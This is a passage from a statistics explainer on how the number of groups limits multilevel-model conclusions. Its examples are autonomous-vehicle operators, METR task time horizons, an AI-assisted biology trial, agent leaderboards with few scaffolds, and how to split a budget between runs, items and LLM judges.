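| Spread between operators, as a multiple of the estimate | Miles the prior counts for | Newcomer's rate | Chance that its true rate is above 0.8 |
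|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 15,100 | 0.39 | 1% |
| 1 | 4,900 | 0.53 | 13% |
| 3.7 | 350 | 0.76 | 40% |

The newcomer's record is the same in every row. A regulator who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would restrict the newcomer in the second and third rows but not in the first.

The last row of the table is probably too extreme. A gamma distribution that wide puts about 70% of operators below 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles, but none of the four companies had a rate that low. The chi-squared formula assumes a normal distribution, which fits rates poorly. On the other hand, the table leaves out the uncertainty in the mean, whose 95% interval runs from below zero to 0.63. A fuller analysis would vary both the mean and the spread, but would still have data from only four companies.

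### Few tasks where they matter most

Tasks can be the groups that limit a conclusion, and a large test may contain very few of the relevant ones. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

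If a model always solves three of five tasks and never solves the other two, the 95% interval for its success rate on tasks of that kind is 15% to 95%, so the horizon could easily be above or below their length. Running the model a hundred more times on the same five tasks would not narrow the interval. The shorter tasks help to estimate the horizon only through the fitted curve, which assumes that success keeps declining with length in the same way. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

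A trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory had a similar problem. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Only 4 of 77 participants with language models and 5 of 76 without them did so. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

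Because so few succeeded, Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a Bayesian multilevel model to all five tasks, with random effects for participants and partial pooling across tasks. It gave a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for completing the core tasks. Pooling turned an estimate that slightly favored the internet group into one that favored the group with language models. The new estimate draws on tasks that more people finished, such as growing cells, where 69% succeeded with language models and 55% without. This is sensible if language models help about equally with every task, but the transcripts give some reason to doubt that. The language models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for cloning DNA.

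They also used the model to predict the effect on a new task of the same general kind. The estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), and they concluded that an effect above 2.62 was unlikely. That upper limit depends on how much the benefit varies from task to task. The 153 participants provide plenty of data on how people vary, but with only five tasks, the spread between tasks would be uncertain by a factor of almost five even if each task's effect were known exactly. The upper limit therefore depends partly on the prior for that spread. A trial with ten times as many participants would estimate each of the five effects much better, but this uncertainty would remain unless the trial also included more tasks. Several alternative models gave similar pooled results, but they all used the same tasks, which were steps in one workflow and not a random sample of laboratory work.

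### Groups with nothing in common

Suppose one laboratory tests models A and B with scaffold X and gets scores of 60% and 70%. Another tests C and D with scaffold Y on the same tasks and gets 50% and 60%. A and B average 10 points more than C and D. Either better models or a better scaffold could explain the whole gap, because raising Y's effect by 10 points and lowering the effects of C and D by 10 leaves every predicted score unchanged.

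A multilevel model will divide the gap anyway. Ignoring sampling error, it assigns the scaffolds the share

2σ²(scaffold) / (2σ²(scaffold) + σ²(model))

If models and scaffolds vary equally, an estimated 6.7 of the 10 points come from the scaffolds. If the standard deviation among scaffolds is half that among models, the estimate is 3.3 points. Two scaffolds provide almost no evidence about which assumption is right, so the comparison of B with C depends on the prior.

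Testing B with scaffold Y could largely settle this. If B scores 62%, then Y lowers scores by about 8 points, and C and D are only about 2 points behind on average. But every comparison between the two laboratories would then depend on B, so if Y suits B unusually badly, all the comparisons would be wrong by the same amount. Testing several models with both scaffolds would be much safer.

Hardy and colleagues check for such links by drawing a network of benchmarks, models and scaffolds, with a line between any two that appear together. They then ask three questions. The first is whether the network is connected. The second is whether the design can separate two variance components at all, which requires pairs of observations that share one grouping but not the other. For example, separating a scaffold's general quality from its fit with one benchmark requires testing the same scaffold on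 several benchmarks. The third is whether there are enough data for a precise estimate, since there may be too few even if the first two conditions hold.

Their leaderboard is connected, but only weakly in places. Nine models appear on all nine benchmarks, which connects the models well. One general-purpose scaffold covers eight benchmarks, but the ninth, Online-Mind2Web, shares a scaffold only with AssistantBench. About 32% of the combinations of task and model have only one attempt. If that attempt is removed, the fitted model has no data specific to that combination and relies on its general assumptions.

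### Why few groups support few predictors

Each group-level predictor uses up one of the k − 1 comparisons that k groups provide. A predictor unrelated to the outcome explains, on average, 1 / (k − 1) of the variance between groups, which is a third with four groups and a tenth with eleven. With four groups, any three different predictors will usually fit any results perfectly.

In the sepsis study, dividing the four hospitals into tertiary centers and others accounted for about 85% of the variance in accuracy. But four hospitals can form two pairs in only three ways, so an arbitrary pairing had a one in three chance of giving the same result. Two other characteristics each accounted for about 65% of the variance. An irrelevant characteristic measured on a continuous scale has about a one in eight chance of accounting for at least that much. If an analyst tries three irrelevant characteristics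 that are unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one of them does so is about one in three.

With only two groups, it is impossible to separate the effect of a group-level predictor from the effects of other differences between the groups. Most benchmarks on the agent leaderboard compare two scaffolds, one general-purpose and one built for the benchmark. Results from any one of these benchmarks can't show whether specialization or some other difference between the scaffolds explains the gap in performance.

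### Dividing a fixed budget

More groups are usually worth more than more observations per group, but they also cost more. If each group costs c(group) to add and each observation costs c(obs), the number of observations per group that gives the most precise mean for the money is

m = √( (c(group) / c(obs)) × (σ² / τ²) )

where σ² is the variance of a single observation within a group. Expensive groups and noisy observations call for more observations per group, and large differences between groups call for fewer.

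Suppose a training run costs $1,000, a test item costs 10 cents, and the developer has $10,000. With the variances from the five-run example, the formula gives about 2,800 items per run, so the budget covers nearly eight runs. The table shows what the developer could expect from different ways of dividing the budget between runs and items, assuming each run is tested on separate items.

| Runs | Items per run | Standard error of the mean (points) | 95% interval for the mean | Typical 95% interval for τ (points) |
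|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23,333 | 1.00 | ± 4.3 | 0.8 to 10.9 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.79 | ± 2.2 | 0.9 to 5.1 |
| 8 | 2,500 | 0.69 | ± 1.6 | 0.9 to 3.9 |
| 9 | 1,111 | 0.74 | ± 1.7 | 0.4 to 4.0 |

For the same budget, moving from three runs to eight cuts the interval for the mean by more than half. The choice does not have to be exact, which helps because the developer has to make it before knowing τ. If τ were twice as large as assumed, nine runs would be slightly better than eight, but the variance of the mean would differ by only about 3%.

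Anand worked out how best to divide a fixed number of calls to language-model judges on MT-Bench between questions and judges. The best division is 30 questions and 4 judges for 120 calls, 60 questions and 6 judges for 360 calls, and 108 questions and 10 judges for 1,080 calls, although he had only nine judges. The best division never had a judge score the same answer twice. Measuring a judge's own inconsistency requires repeats, however, so a small side study with them is useful.

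Adding judges reduces the number of judgments needed, by an amount that depends on how much reliability the evaluator wants. Under MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, a reliability of 0.75 takes 60 judgments per system with two judges scoring 30 questions, and 77 with one judge. A reliability of 0.78 takes 90 judgments with three judges and 209 with one.

For leaderboards, spreading the tasks over more benchmarks helps in the same way, provided that a new benchmark takes few resources to set up. Hardy and colleagues also tested how few tasks are enough by drawing random subsets of tasks from all nine benchmarks. With 5 tasks per benchmark, the top model matched the one in the full data 64% of the time. This rose to 83% with 15 tasks and 99% with 30. Because the subsets used the same scaffolds and benchmarks as the full data, the test shows how well fewer tasks reproduce the existing ranking,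 but it can't show whether other scaffolds would produce that ranking.

Sometimes no more groups exist, or the decision concerns only one group. A regulator can't create more operators, but it can wait for the newcomer to drive more miles. If the newcomer kept the same raw rate over 50,000 miles, the estimates across the plausible values of τ would range from 0.67 to 0.80, instead of from 0.39 to 0.76.
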